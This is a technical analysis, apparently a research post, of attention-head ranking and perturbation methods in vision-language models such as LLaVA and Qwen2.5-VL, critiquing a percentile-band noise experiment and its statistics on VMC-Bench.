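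This distribution may not fully apply to the bands of Xi and colleagues, who measure attention to everything outside the image and do not subtract a baseline. A head that always attends to the image gets a high score under their method but can get zero under that of Li and colleagues. The skew still shows that equal steps in rank can be unequal steps in score.

A band can also group heads that do different things, because it only requires them to have similar attention totals. A head that always gives the image 40% of its attention has the same average as one that gives it 80% on half the prompts and nothing on the others, so both can fall in the middle of the ranking. Heads with identical attention can also produce different outputs. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) proves that scores based on weighted sums of attention give two such heads the same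 value even when their output projections differ.

### How a wide band dilutes a few important heads

Suppose the top 5% of a model's heads account for half the total score. Their average score is $0.5/0.05 = 10$ times the average for the whole model. The top 30% can account for at most the entire score, so their average is at most $1/0.3 \approx 3.3$ times the model's. Widening the selection from 5% to 30% therefore cuts the average score to a third or less.

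The effect on accuracy depends on where the important heads fall in the ranking. Suppose that only 6 of the 192 heads in layers 18 to 23 of LLaVA-1.5-7B contribute to visual grounding, and that perturbing each of them lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Suppose also that perturbing any of the 192 heads lowers accuracy by a further 0.05 points because it disturbs the computation. If these losses are additive, the results are as follows.

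| Heads perturbed | Important heads among them | Total loss (points) | Loss per head (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only the important heads (6) | 6 | 9.3 | 1.55 |
| A 30% band (58) | 6 | 11.9 | 0.21 |
| A 30% band (58) | 2 | 5.9 | 0.10 |
| A 30% band (58) | 0 | 2.9 | 0.05 |

A band of 58 heads that contains all six important ones still stands out, with a loss of 11.9 points compared with 2.9 for a band that contains none of them. But the result doesn't show that the other 52 heads are irrelevant, so someone could easily report, mistakenly, that the model has 58 visual heads.

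If two of the important heads fall in each of the three 30% bands, perturbing any one band causes a loss of 5.9 points. Visual processing then appears to be spread evenly over the ranking, even though only six of the 192 heads contribute to it. This could happen if the visual attention score is a poor guide to what heads do.

A good score could produce an even more misleading result. Suppose the only important head in each layer is also the most visual head in that layer. All six important heads then lie in the last tenth of the ranking, which the three separate bands leave out. Perturbing each band causes a drop of only 2.9 points, so the layers seem to contain no important visual heads.

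Narrower bands near the visual end would help, for example with cuts at 0.90 and 0.95. But in a layer of 32 heads, the top 5% is only one or two heads, so fine cuts work better on a ranking of all heads in the model. The bands would also differ in size, so a fair comparison would need a separate random control for each size.

### Heads that change places

A band is a fixed set of heads only if the researchers rank the heads once and keep the ranking. If they rank again for each batch of questions, the 0.3–0.6 band may contain different heads each time. If they rank during the perturbed run, the perturbation itself can affect the ranking. For example, changing the attention in layer 18 alters the input to layer 19 and may change how its heads rank. Ranking in advance on the intact model avoids both problems, provided the ranking also holds for the test questions.

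Rankings are quite stable across similar prompts. Li and colleagues ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B on separate sets of only 20 image-retrieval examples and found a rank correlation of 0.986. The top 5% of heads overlapped by 85% on average. Most of the disagreement came from heads close to the cutoff, since 94.4% of the heads that made the top 5% in only one set were in the top 7% in the other.

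Changing the prompts has a larger effect. Across the six models, prompts of 8,000 and 128,000 tokens shared on average only 60% of their top image-retrieval heads. In Qwen3-VL-32B, the heads selected only for the short prompts were in layer 33 on average, and those selected only for the long ones were in layer 52. Questions in an ordinary benchmark vary much less in length but differ in other ways. Bi and colleagues found that naming an object in a question made some otherwise inactive heads, such as head 12 in layer 30, attend to the image.

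A high correlation across the whole model can also hide reordering within a layer. Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026), in *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift*, ranked the heads of three small text-only models by attention to the first token, before and after compressing the models' weights to four bits. The correlation over all heads was at least 0.98 in every model, but within layer 22 of Qwen2.5-0.5B it was 0.033, so the order after compression was almost unrelated to the order before. The overall correlation was high largely because compression preserved the differences between layers.

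Their experiment uses no images and does not change the prompt, but attention to the first token is part of the non-visual mass that Xi and colleagues use. Bands formed within layers depend on a stable order of heads within each layer, which a correlation over the whole model is not enough to establish.

### Heads that do not act separately

Suppose two heads both copy the colour of the kettle to the question, and either one is enough for a correct answer. If one is in the 0.3–0.6 band and the other in 0.6–0.9, perturbing either band alone leaves the answer correct, so both heads seem unnecessary. Perturbing a wider band that includes both would make the answer wrong because no backup remains, even if the additional heads are no more visual than the others.

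Such backup is plausible in vision-language models. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off a single head made no significant difference to the model's output on most samples. Its proposed method switches off 75% of the heads at a time to reduce the influence of interactions between them. When more than half were switched off, the method could account for the model's behaviour with fewer heads. Perturbing whole bands has a similar advantage over testing heads one by one, but only when the heads that back each other up are in the same band.

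Some heads also share keys and values by design. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, each head has its own, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses grouped-query attention to save memory. Each of its layers has 28 heads and only four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set. Those seven heads still have different queries and attention weights. As *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* explains, software copies the shared values for each head before applying the weights, so an experimenter can change one head without changing the other six.

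A 30% band contains eight or nine of a layer's 28 heads, so it can cover at most one complete group of seven. Unperturbed heads can therefore still read at least three of the four sets of values. If those heads attend to the same patches, they can copy much of the same information. The similarity between heads varies by model. *ProxyAttn* (2025) used a few representative heads to estimate which parts of a long text mattered. One head could represent all 32 in a Llama model, while a Qwen model with seven heads per key needed about four. When heads are this similar, a small difference in score can put nearly identical heads in different bands.

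Researchers can test for such interactions by dividing the full ranking into separate bands, perturbing each one separately, and adding up the losses. If perturbing all the heads together causes a much larger loss than this sum, heads in different bands probably compensate for each other. Xi and colleagues never perturb the last tenth of the ranking on its own, so their results do not quite allow this test.

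### What bands can find that top-k selection cannot

A top-k test covers only one end of the ranking. If removing the top 5% of heads does more harm than removing random heads, the top heads matter, but we learn little about how the remaining 95% differ from one another. Perturbing each band separately can reveal those differences. For instance, Xi and colleagues found that most models tolerated changes to the middle of the ranking better than changes to the text end.

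The bottom of the ranking is worth testing because image information can reach the answer indirectly, through the text of the question. The heads that carry the kettle's colour over the last step attend from text to text, so a top-k selection leaves them out, but perturbing the lowest band would disturb them. Accuracy could also fall because the perturbation damages ordinary language processing. Testing the same band on questions without images would help to distinguish these two causes.

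Comparing bands also tests whether the score identifies the heads a model needs to use the image. If it does, perturbing bands of equal size should hurt performance more as their visual attention increases. If the drop in performance stays level or shrinks, either the score is a poor guide to what the heads do, or other heads compensate enough to hide the importance of the visual ones.

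## Perturbing the chosen heads

An experimenter can perturb a head at three stages: the scores $z_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$ that enter the softmax, the weights $A_{ij}$ that come out of it, or the output $o_i$. "Removing" a head and "adding noise" can each refer to a change at any of these stages, but the effects differ greatly. For a claim about grounding, the most important difference is whether the perturbed head still passes on any information from the image.

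### Adding a bias to the scores

Masking, boosting and steering are versions of the same edit. The experimenter adds a number $b_j$ to the score for each position $j$, which changes the weights to

$$\tilde A_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}\,e^{b_j}}{\sum_{k \le i} A_{ik}\,e^{b_k}} .$$

For masking, Kadir and Sonntag set $b_j = -10^4$ for every visual token and leave the text tokens unchanged. The chosen heads then receive no information directly from the image, though they can still get visual information from the question words.

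Masking a head's visual positions makes the softmax redistribute their attention over the remaining positions. If the head's visual mass was $m$, its weights on text are multiplied by $1/(1-m)$, which is about 1.1 for $m = 0.1$ and 10 for $m = 0.9$. Masking therefore distorts attention to text most in the most visual heads, and this distortion could cause some of the extra damage from masking a top band. The distortion does little harm if the extra attention falls on a first token with a small value vector, as attention sinks often have.

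Setting the image weights to zero after the softmax, without rescaling the others, avoids the problem. This removes exactly the image's contribution, $W_O\sum_{j \in V} A_{ij} v_j$, from the head's output and leaves the text's contribution unchanged, but the weights no longer add up to one.

To boost part of a prompt, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, multiply its weights by a factor $\beta$ and divide all the weights by their new sum. This is the same as a bias of $\log \beta$. For a head with visual mass $m$, the weights on the image grow by

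$$\gamma = \frac{\beta}{1 - m + \beta m}.$$

With $\beta = 2$, the visual mass of a text head nearly doubles, from 0.05 to 0.095, while that of a visual head rises only from 0.80 to 0.89. Gupta and colleagues express $\gamma$ in terms of attention averaged over all heads and layers, but the division happens within each head, so the actual factor varies between heads.

Steering uses extreme biases. Kadir and Sonntag add $10^4$ to the scores for the target region and subtract $10^4$ from those for the rest of the image, the default in Gandikota and Bau's code. The text's scores don't change, but the region's are now so much higher that the text loses all its weight. Steering therefore stops a head from attending to the question as well as redirecting it to the region. Any head will give the region all its attention, even one that normally gives it a ten-thousandth, so the test shows what a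 head could pass on from the region, whether or not it ever does so without steering.

At this strength, the number format can matter. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which representable numbers near 10,000 are 64 apart. If the software adds the bias in this format, rounding erases the ordinary differences between scores in the region, and the head attends to all of it evenly.

The table applies these edits to the invented head called Object, which put 0.36 of its attention on the kettle.

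| Edit | First token | Kettle | Rest of image | Other text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Mask the image before the softmax | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Zero the image weights after the softmax | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Boost the image, $\beta = 2$ | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Steer to the kettle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Steer to the stove | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

### The three shared attention priors

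Xi and colleagues replace the learned attention scores with a shared attention prior (SAP) in every chosen head of every chosen layer. The values and output projection are unchanged, so each head still copies real content, but its queries and keys no longer determine where that content comes from. They tried three kinds of attention pattern.

One perturbation replaces the language model's scores with attention maps from the image encoder's last layer, which record how much each patch attends to every other patch. Some models merge neighbouring patches before the language model receives them, and those in the Qwen family turn each 2 × 2 block into one visual token. For these models, Xi and colleagues average the map over each block so that its size matches the number of visual tokens. They reason that an encoder trained on visual tasks should provide a sensible guide to the picture.

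Patch complexity requires no neural network at all. The researchers first convert every pixel to a grey level,

$$g = 0.299\,R + 0.587\,G + 0.114\,B .$$

For a patch $p$ of $H \times W$ pixels, they then average the differences between neighbouring pixels, horizontally and vertically:

$$G_x(p) = \frac{1}{H(W-1)}\sum_{u=1}^{H}\sum_{v=1}^{W-1}\bigl|g(u,v+1)-g(u,v)\bigr|,$$

$$G_y(p) = \frac{1}{(H-1)W}\sum_{u=1}^{H-1}\sum_{v=1}^{W}\bigl|g(u+1,v)-g(u,v)\bigr| .$$

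The sum $G_x + G_y$ measures edge strength. Adding the variance of the grey levels gives the complexity

$$c(p) = G_x(p) + G_y(p) + \operatorname{Var}(g).$$

A patch of blank wall scores close to zero, and a patch containing the kettle's outline scores much higher. These scores are the same whether the question is about the kettle or the curtains. Because the formula uses only grey levels, it also misses a border between a red and a green of equal brightness.

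In the noise mode, Xi and colleagues directly replace the scores with a tensor of Gaussian random numbers of the same shape, which contains no information about the image or the question.

### What a head passes on under noise

Xi and colleagues do not state whether they apply the noise before or after the softmax, but their description suggests before. They describe replacing "scores" and use a different term, normalized attention weight, when they rank the heads. They also apply the causal mask after the replacement, and this mask normally acts on scores before the softmax.

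Using the noise as the final weights would be very destructive. About half the weights would be negative, and they would not generally sum to one. With 576 independent weights of unit variance, the weighted sum would typically be $\sqrt{576} = 24$ times as long as a value vector, whereas a weighted average cannot be longer than the longest value vector. Models that answered about as well as before probably did not receive outputs that large.

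So suppose the noise does enter before the softmax, as independent scores $z_j$ with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ for $n$ visual tokens. A standard measure of how many tokens a weighted average really uses is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_j^2} = \frac{\left(\sum_j e^{z_j}\right)^2}{\sum_j e^{2z_j}},$$

where $w_j$ are the resulting weights. It equals $n$ for an even spread and 1 if a single token gets everything. For Gaussian scores, $e^{z}$ has mean $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ and $e^{2z}$ has mean $e^{2\sigma^2}$. With many tokens, each sum is close to $n$ times its mean, so

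$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n^2 e^{\sigma^2}}{n\,e^{2\sigma^2}} = n\,e^{-\sigma^2}.$$

At unit variance and 576 tokens, the head averages over the equivalent of $576/e \approx 212$ patches, scattered at random across the image.

Such an average is very close to the plain average of all 576 value vectors. If $s$ is the typical (root-mean-square) distance of a single value vector from the plain average, the noisy output lies about

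$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{eff}}} - \frac{1}{n}} = s\sqrt{\frac{e-1}{576}} \approx 0.055\,s$$

away from it. The randomness itself therefore hardly matters, and the intervention is nearly the same as forcing the head to attend evenly to the whole image.

A kettle that covers a tenth of the picture now gets about a tenth of the image attention, compared with nine tenths in the Object head, so its colour is mixed with those of the wall and the stove. But the head still passes on a blurred summary of the scene, built from vectors that already contain some context from the encoder. That summary may well be enough to answer whether the photograph shows a kitchen, though probably not to read a small label.

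Noise of this kind tests whether the model needs these heads to select particular parts of the image, not whether it needs the image or even whether it needs these heads to have access to the image. The model could tolerate noise in a band of heads and still perform much worse when the image is masked from that band.

The conclusion depends on the variance, which Xi and colleagues do not give. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the effective number of patches is about 449. With $\sigma = 2$, the formula gives about 11, but this is only a rough estimate because a few extreme scores then have a large influence. A head that averages over a dozen random patches outputs something quite different from a summary of the scene.

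Entering the other two priors before the softmax can flatten them. The encoder's map, for example, already consists of weights between 0 and 1. Suppose it gives 0.2 to a patch of kettle and 0.001 to a patch of wall, a ratio of 200 to 1. Used as scores, these numbers produce weights in the ratio $e^{0.2}/e^{0.001} \approx 1.22$, so the head attends to the two patches almost equally. Taking logarithms first would preserve the 200-to-1 ratio.

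The effect of patch complexity depends on the scale of the grey levels. If they run from 0 to 1, an edge patch might score 0.19 and a wall patch 0.01, which gives the edge only 20% more weight. If they run from 0 to 255, the variance is 65,025 times larger, so scores differ by thousands and the most complex patch gets practically all the attention.

Unless Xi and colleagues rescaled the priors, the encoder's map and perhaps patch complexity also reduce to nearly even averaging. This could explain why the three modes usually gave similar accuracies. One test would be to set every score to zero, which makes the averaging exactly even. If accuracy stayed the same, the priors' patterns would not be affecting it.

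### Which scores the prior replaces

A head's scores form a matrix in which the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the score for position $i$ attending to position $j$. Xi and colleagues do not specify which rows and columns they replace, and there are at least three possibilities.

The perturbation may have replaced only the block in which visual tokens attend to one another. The encoder's map fits this block exactly, since it has a row and a column for each patch. The word "kettle" could then still attend to the kettle's patches with its learned scores, so the experiment would test only whether patches need to exchange information.

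Replacing the visual columns in every row with noise would blur the image information that the words receive and change how much attention the image gets. Adding 5 to all of a row's scores leaves the softmax unchanged, so the general level of a head's scores is arbitrary. That level matters once noise centred on zero replaces only some of the scores. The exponentials of 576 unit-variance noise scores add up to about 950. If the exponentials of the text scores add up to 100, the image gets 90% of the attention, and if they add up to 20,000, it gets less than 5%.

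If the noise covers every column, including text, the image gets about 89% of the attention in a prompt of 650 tokens, regardless of the head's original attention pattern. This drastically changes a text head. For example, if a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a first token with a value vector of length 0.1, and the average value vector over the other tokens has length 1, its output normally has a length of at most about 0.19. Under noise, the length rises to about 1, so a head that normally contributes little now has a large output. Perturbing a band at the text end could then lower accuracy by adding image content where the head normally adds almost nothing, as well as by breaking links between words, and neither effect would show how the unperturbed model uses the image.

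### Removing or replacing the whole output

Researchers can also change a head's output $o_i$ directly instead of changing where the head attends. The simplest way is to set the output to zero, $\tilde o_i = 0$, which Li and colleagues do by zeroing all of the head's attention weights after the softmax. This removes everything the head does, including any processing of text, so a drop in accuracy on image questions does not show that the missing information was visual.

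A narrower test blocked only the weights that carried information from the evidence to the question and the response, and left the rest of the head intact. Retrieval still failed badly, which suggests that the heads' access to the evidence mattered, and not just their other functions. This test requires knowing where the evidence is, so it would be hard to apply to a general benchmark.

A zero output can also be unusual in itself. Suppose a head adds roughly the same vector to the residual stream for every prompt. Later layers have learned with that vector present, and removing it may disrupt them although it carried no information about any particular image. Averaging over $N$ other prompts avoids this:

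$$\tilde o_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} o_i(x_n).$$

The constant part survives and the part that depends on the prompt disappears.

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, use a different average. They replace the output of head $h$ with the mean output of the other heads in its layer,

$$\tilde a_h = \frac{1}{H-1}\sum_{h' \ne h} a_{h'},$$

where $a_h$ is the head's weighted sum of values before the output projection. They intend this to preserve the overall structure of the layer while hiding what head $h$ contributed. However, each head learns its own value matrix, so the fifth number in one head's vector has no fixed relation to the fifth number in another's. Head $h$'s part of the output projection then treats the mixture as if it were its own output. If the 31 other vectors in a layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B had equal lengths and unrelated directions, their mean would have only $1/\sqrt{31}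 \approx 0.18$ of that length. The method would then be close to zeroing the head and adding a small arbitrary vector.

Resampling replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt chosen at random. The inserted vector is realistic but carries information about the wrong picture. If that picture contains a green kettle, the model may answer "green" even though it would have guessed "red" with no information from the head. Resampling can cause a larger loss than averaging because it adds false information as well as removing true information.

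Activation patching makes the choice of the other prompt deliberate. Wang and colleagues edit one property of an image, such as the colour of an object, and leave the rest as it was. They run the model on both versions, then insert activations from the original run into the run with the edited image. If $\tilde\ell$ is the score (logit) of the original answer on the edited image and $\hat\ell$ is its score after the insertion, the effect is

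$$\Delta\ell = \hat\ell - \tilde\ell .$$

A large positive value means the inserted activations helped restore "red" even though the image now shows a green kettle. Both sets of activations come from realistic, nearly identical pictures, so the comparison isolates the colour far better than adding noise or zeroing. A successful restoration shows that these activations can bring the answer back, but the model may also be able to produce it without them.

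Wang and colleagues patched whole attention modules and feed-forward networks because patching each head separately would have taken too much computation. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly for the original image and incorrectly for the edited one. This excludes answers based on common associations, such as "yellow" for a green banana, but it also limits the measured effects to questions where the image clearly mattered.

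They used a gentler change only for individual heads. They multiplied a head's output by $1 + \lambda$ if removing it had lowered the probability of correct answers, and by $1 - \lambda$ if it had seemed to promote wrong ones. They scaled $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 within each group, so the strongest helpful head's output doubled, the strongest harmful head's output became zero, and the weakest head's output in each group did not change.

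### Rows, timing and strength

An experimenter also has to decide at which token positions to perturb the chosen heads. Gupta and colleagues use "lazy blocking" to mean that only the token being generated loses access to the image, so image information can still reach it indirectly through earlier words. Their alternative, total blocking, stops every position after the image from attending to it. When only a band of heads is blocked, even total blocking leaves this indirect route partly open, because heads outside the band can still carry image information to the question.

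Kadir and Sonntag steer their chosen heads at every row of the attention matrix, including the rows of the visual tokens. If the system prompt comes before the image, a patch that precedes the target region can then attend only to the system prompt in those heads. The edit therefore changes the patches' vectors as well as what the words receive from them. Restricting the edit to the question's rows would leave the patches' vectors unchanged and give a cleaner test of how information passes from the image to the question.

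When a mask starts also matters, because software stores the keys and values from prompt processing and reuses them during generation. A mask that starts with the first generated token therefore cannot remove image information already stored for the question tokens. Li and colleagues perturbed the chosen heads during both prompt processing and generation because this did much more damage than perturbing them during generation alone.

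Strength is usually all or nothing, although it need not be. An experimenter could mix the old and new patterns,

$$\tilde A = (1-t)\,A + t\,P,$$

and raise $t$ from 0 to 1. A loss that grows steadily with $t$ would be easier to attribute to the missing selection than a sudden collapse near the end, which might mean that the model had stopped functioning normally.

A model can collapse in this way because strong changes produce vectors that did not occur in training. Wang and colleagues raise this concern about heavy noise added to images, and it also applies to activations inside the model. Li and colleagues observed a clear symptom in Qwen3-VL-8B, which sometimes repeated the same phrase until it reached the length limit. This happened in 1% of its answers to questions about long documents when they removed the top 1% of image-retrieval heads, in 6% when they removed the top 5%, and in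 28% when they removed the top 10%. A benchmark counts these answers as wrong, although the cause may be a failure to generate text rather than a failure to read the image.

How unnatural the result is depends heavily on where the noise enters. In a separate analysis, Xi and colleagues replaced the entire output of attention with Gaussian noise that matched its mean and variance. They measured the disturbance on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines movement into new directions with a change in the number of directions in use. Normal attention scored 0.06 and the noise scored 0.61. Randomizing the attention scores is much milder, because the head still produces a weighted average of real value vectors. This blurs the image rather than overwriting the head's output with meaningless numbers.

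### How later components compensate

Besides redundancy between heads, self-repair can also hide the effect of a perturbation. Later parts of the model may change what they do once the information is missing. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) described an early case in GPT-2 small, a text-only model. In sentences where John gives something to Mary, certain heads copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. After the researchers knocked out those heads, other heads that had contributed little before took over the copying.

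McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed a whole attention layer from a language model, a later one often compensated by increasing its support for the same answer. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and could have taught the model to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from models of several families and also found compensation, though it was incomplete and varied a good deal between prompts.

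When a head is removed, part of the model's compensation comes from its final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard length. This happens even if no other head changes. Suppose the head's output has length 3 and everything else adds up to a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length is 5 with the head and 4 without it, so removing the head makes everything else a quarter larger after normalisation.

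Researchers can estimate self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the logit of "red", with its total effect, which is the fall in that logit when they remove the head. If the direct effect is 2.0 and the total effect is only 0.5, other components have made up 1.5. This works for heads that write to the last position. A head that brings the colour to the word "kettle" has no direct effect on the answer and affects it only through later heads that use the information at that word.

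Another approach is to record the attention weights of all later heads in the intact model and hold them fixed during the perturbed run. This prevents later heads from recovering the missing information by attending more to the image. If accuracy falls much further than it does without fixed weights, changes in later heads' attention had been compensating for part of the loss. Feed-forward networks can still adapt, so this test does not completely rule out compensation.

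In the band experiment, LLaVA-1.5-7B has more room to compensate for the perturbation than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because eight intact layers follow its altered ones. In Qwen, the altered layers run to the end of the model, so only the unperturbed heads and the feed-forward networks in those layers can compensate. If both models tolerate noise in a band, repair in later layers may explain more of the tolerance in LLaVA, while Qwen may rely more on the image information that the noisy heads still deliver.

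## What the percentile-band experiment found

Xi and colleagues compared all five bands in detail in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Adding noise to the 0.3–0.6 band raised each model's score slightly, while adding it to the 0.0–0.3 band lowered each score by 2 to 20 percentage points.

### The questions

The accuracies come from VMC-Bench, which Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*. They built it from 20 existing datasets of questions about images and used GPT-4o agents to write plausible wrong answers. Every question has four options, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy. Human experts scored 91.7%.

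The published accuracies show that Xi and colleagues used 8,018 of the benchmark's 9,018 questions. On the MMVet part, for example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 71.22%, 73.38%, 71.94%, 72.66% and 75.54% under the five bands, which correspond to 99, 102, 100, 101 and 105 correct answers out of 139. Calculating the sizes of all 20 parts this way gives a total of 8,018, the size of the benchmark's test set. The other 1,000 questions form a validation set.

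The overall score is the unweighted average of the 20 accuracies, so one MMVet question counts about three times as much as a question from a part with more than 400 questions.

### Accuracy in each band

| Model (altered layers) | Intact | Band 0.0–0.3 | Band 0.3–0.6 | Band 0.6–0.9 | Band 0.2–0.8 | All heads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (1–27) | 74.34 | 70.35 | 74.76 | 74.06 | 73.86 | 70.98 |
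| LLaVA-1.5-7B (18–23) | 48.71 | 46.78 | 49.87 | 48.90 | 50.70 | 47.05 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B (21–27) | 66.79 | 47.26 | 67.80 | 67.76 | 66.29 | 30.14 |

The intact scores come from a separate table that compares noise with the two other attention priors. The band results are not labeled by type of prior, but they must be for noise, because the default band in each model (0.2–0.8 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.3–0.6 for the others) has the same accuracy, to the second decimal, as the noise entry in that table.

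Only the first three bands have equal width. Of these, 0.0–0.3 is always the worst, and the other two have similar scores. In LLaVA-OneVision they differ by 0.04 points, or about three questions.

No test replaces only the last tenth of the ranking, but comparing the summed effects of the three bands with the effect of replacing every head gives a rough idea of what it might contribute. In Qwen, replacing the first band lowers the score by 3.99 points, replacing the second raises it by 0.42, and replacing the third lowers it by 0.28, for a net drop of 3.85. Replacing every head lowers it by 3.36. The last tenth therefore adds no visible damage in Qwen, and nothing suggests that heads in different bands compensate for each other.

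In LLaVA-OneVision, the drops from the three bands add up to 17.6 points, while replacing all the heads lowers the score by 36.7 points and leaves the model not far above guessing. The additional 19 points could come from the 14 heads in the last tenth, or from the bands no longer being able to compensate for one another. Testing noise in those 14 heads alone would distinguish between the two explanations.

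### Which layers tolerate noise

Xi and colleagues also moved the noise to other layers in the two LLaVA models. The next table gives the results for blocks of equal size.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B layers | Accuracy | LLaVA-OneVision-7B layers | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| 2–7 | 36.34 | 0–6 | 52.05 |
| 6–11 | 40.30 | 7–13 | 65.37 |
| 12–17 | 46.92 | 14–20 | 66.30 |
| 18–23 | 50.70 | 21–27 | 67.80 |
| 24–29 | 48.95 | | |

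Noise in early layers does far more harm than noise in late layers. Extending the noise over layers 2 to 13 of LLaVA-1.5 lowers accuracy to 30.52, compared with 49.33 when the noise is in the last ten layers (22 to 31).

The researchers compared the bands in the layers with the best results, 18–23 and 21–27, which limits what the comparison can show about grounding. In LLaVA models, much of the visual information reaches the question tokens in the lower and middle layers. Perturbing a band in layers 18–23 may be harmless because its heads act after most of this transfer, whatever their visual attention mass. Perturbing the same band in layers 6–11 might give a very different result.

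### The case for redundancy

Xi and colleagues conclude that replacing attention scores with noise does the least harm in the middle of the ranking and more at the low end. Their explanation is that the lowest band consists mainly of heads that attend to text, so replacing those scores disrupts the representation of the language. Because the models still answer well with noise that carries no information about the image, Xi and colleagues infer that much of the computation of visual attention scores is unnecessary.

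Results on other benchmarks support them. With the default settings, noise changed accuracy by the following numbers of points.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| POPE | +1.27 | +0.97 | +0.64 | +1.07 |
| 3DSRBench | +0.39 | +0.93 | +1.28 | +1.18 |
| HallusionBench | +2.12 | +1.16 | +1.06 | +0.09 |
| RealWorldQA | +1.17 | +0.79 | −0.13 | +2.36 |
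| MMMU | +0.51 | −0.01 | +1.11 | −0.52 |
| MathVista | +0.10 | −0.40 | +1.00 | +0.60 |
| VMC-Bench | +0.35 | +0.42 | +1.99 | +1.01 |

Accuracy rose in 24 of the 28 cases and never fell by more than 0.52 points. At these settings, the models do not depend on whatever the noise removed.

The experiment is part of a wider argument about what each part of a vision-language model does. Xi and colleagues measure how far each module's output takes the residual stream in new directions, and how much it mixes information between tokens. Across 15 models, attention scores 0.06 for new directions and 0.61 for mixing, while feed-forward networks score 0.21 and 0.02. Xi and colleagues conclude that attention rearranges existing information and feed-forward networks introduce new information. They also argue that models often direct attention to the wrong places. In 100 correctly answered POPE questions,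 13.1% of the strong attention links between image patches involved the object being asked about, compared with 4.2% in 100 incorrectly answered ones. The division of labour is plausible, but it does not imply that attention is redundant, because copying the kettle's colour to the question would also count as rearranging existing information, and the answer depends on it.

### Gains and losses compared with sampling error

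A different set of questions would have given slightly different accuracies. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy of 74.34% has a standard error of 0.46 points with all 9,018 questions and 0.49 with 8,018. If two runs used separate sets of 8,018 questions, their difference would have a standard error of about 0.69. The loss of 3.99 points in the lowest band is almost six times as large, so chance cannot account for it. The gain of 0.42 points in the middle band is smaller than the standard error.

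That comparison is too strict, because both runs use the same questions and most answers probably do not change. If a fraction $d$ of the answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the standard error of a small difference is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. This is 0.25 points if 5% of the answers change and 0.35 points if 10% do. The gain is then 1.7 or 1.2 standard errors, which is weak evidence in both cases. A count of the changed answers would allow an exact test, but Xi and colleagues report only accuracies. Repeating the run with new noise would also help.

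Small changes to the test can shift accuracy by a similar amount. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the answer options, the accuracies of six models varied by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Qwen2-VL-7B, the predecessor of the model tested here, varied by 0.2.

Choosing the best band after seeing the results inflates the gain further. If adding noise to any of three bands had no effect, and each measured difference had an independent error of 0.35 points, the best of the three would still show an average gain of about 0.3 points. Xi and colleagues chose their default bands and layers on VMC-Bench and then reported the gains on the same questions. Choosing the settings on the 1,000 validation questions would have avoided this inflation.

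The choice cannot directly explain the gains on POPE, 3DSRBench and HallusionBench, which are not part of VMC-Bench. All 12 results on these three benchmarks are positive, and POPE, with 9,000 questions, gives the most precise estimates, so the small benefit may be real. But POPE asks whether an object is present, and a model can gain accuracy by answering yes more or less often, without getting better at recognizing objects. The four losses are all on benchmarks that contributed questions to VMC-Bench. These have at most 1,000 questions each and standard errors of about 1.5 points or more, so the losses are weak evidence of harm.

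### An uncertain baseline for LLaVA-1.5

LLaVA-1.5-7B appears to gain the most on VMC-Bench, 1.99 points, but the gain depends on the intact model's score of 48.71. Zhang and colleagues measured 51.8 for the same intact model on the same 8,018 questions, also as a plain average over the 20 parts. Their score is 1.1 points higher than the score with noise.

The paper's discussion of layers suggests another value for the baseline. Xi and colleagues say accuracy falls by 13 points for the early layers and by 0.5 points for layers 22 to 31, yet the accuracy for layers 22 to 31, 49.33, is above their baseline. Both falls would be correct if the intact score were about 49.8, in which case the gain from noise would be 0.9 points.

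The two groups' results may differ because of the prompt or how they extracted the answer. Zhang and colleagues told the model to reply with only an option's letter, while Xi and colleagues used each model's default chat format. If the intact model sometimes replied in a form the scoring program could not read, noise might have raised the score by changing the form of its replies.

The gap is largest for reading text in images, where the model with noise averages 67.2 over the two datasets and the intact model of Zhang and colleagues averages 74.0. On charts and documents, the two models score almost the same. Xi and colleagues do not report the intact model's score on each of the 20 parts, so it is unclear whether the noise or the different set-up lowered the reading score.

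### What the noise probably left intact

The most informative result may be Qwen's with every head replaced, which means noise affects every head outside layer 0. The model still answers 91.7% of the TextVQA questions and 92.8% of the OCR-VQA questions, which require it to read words in pictures.

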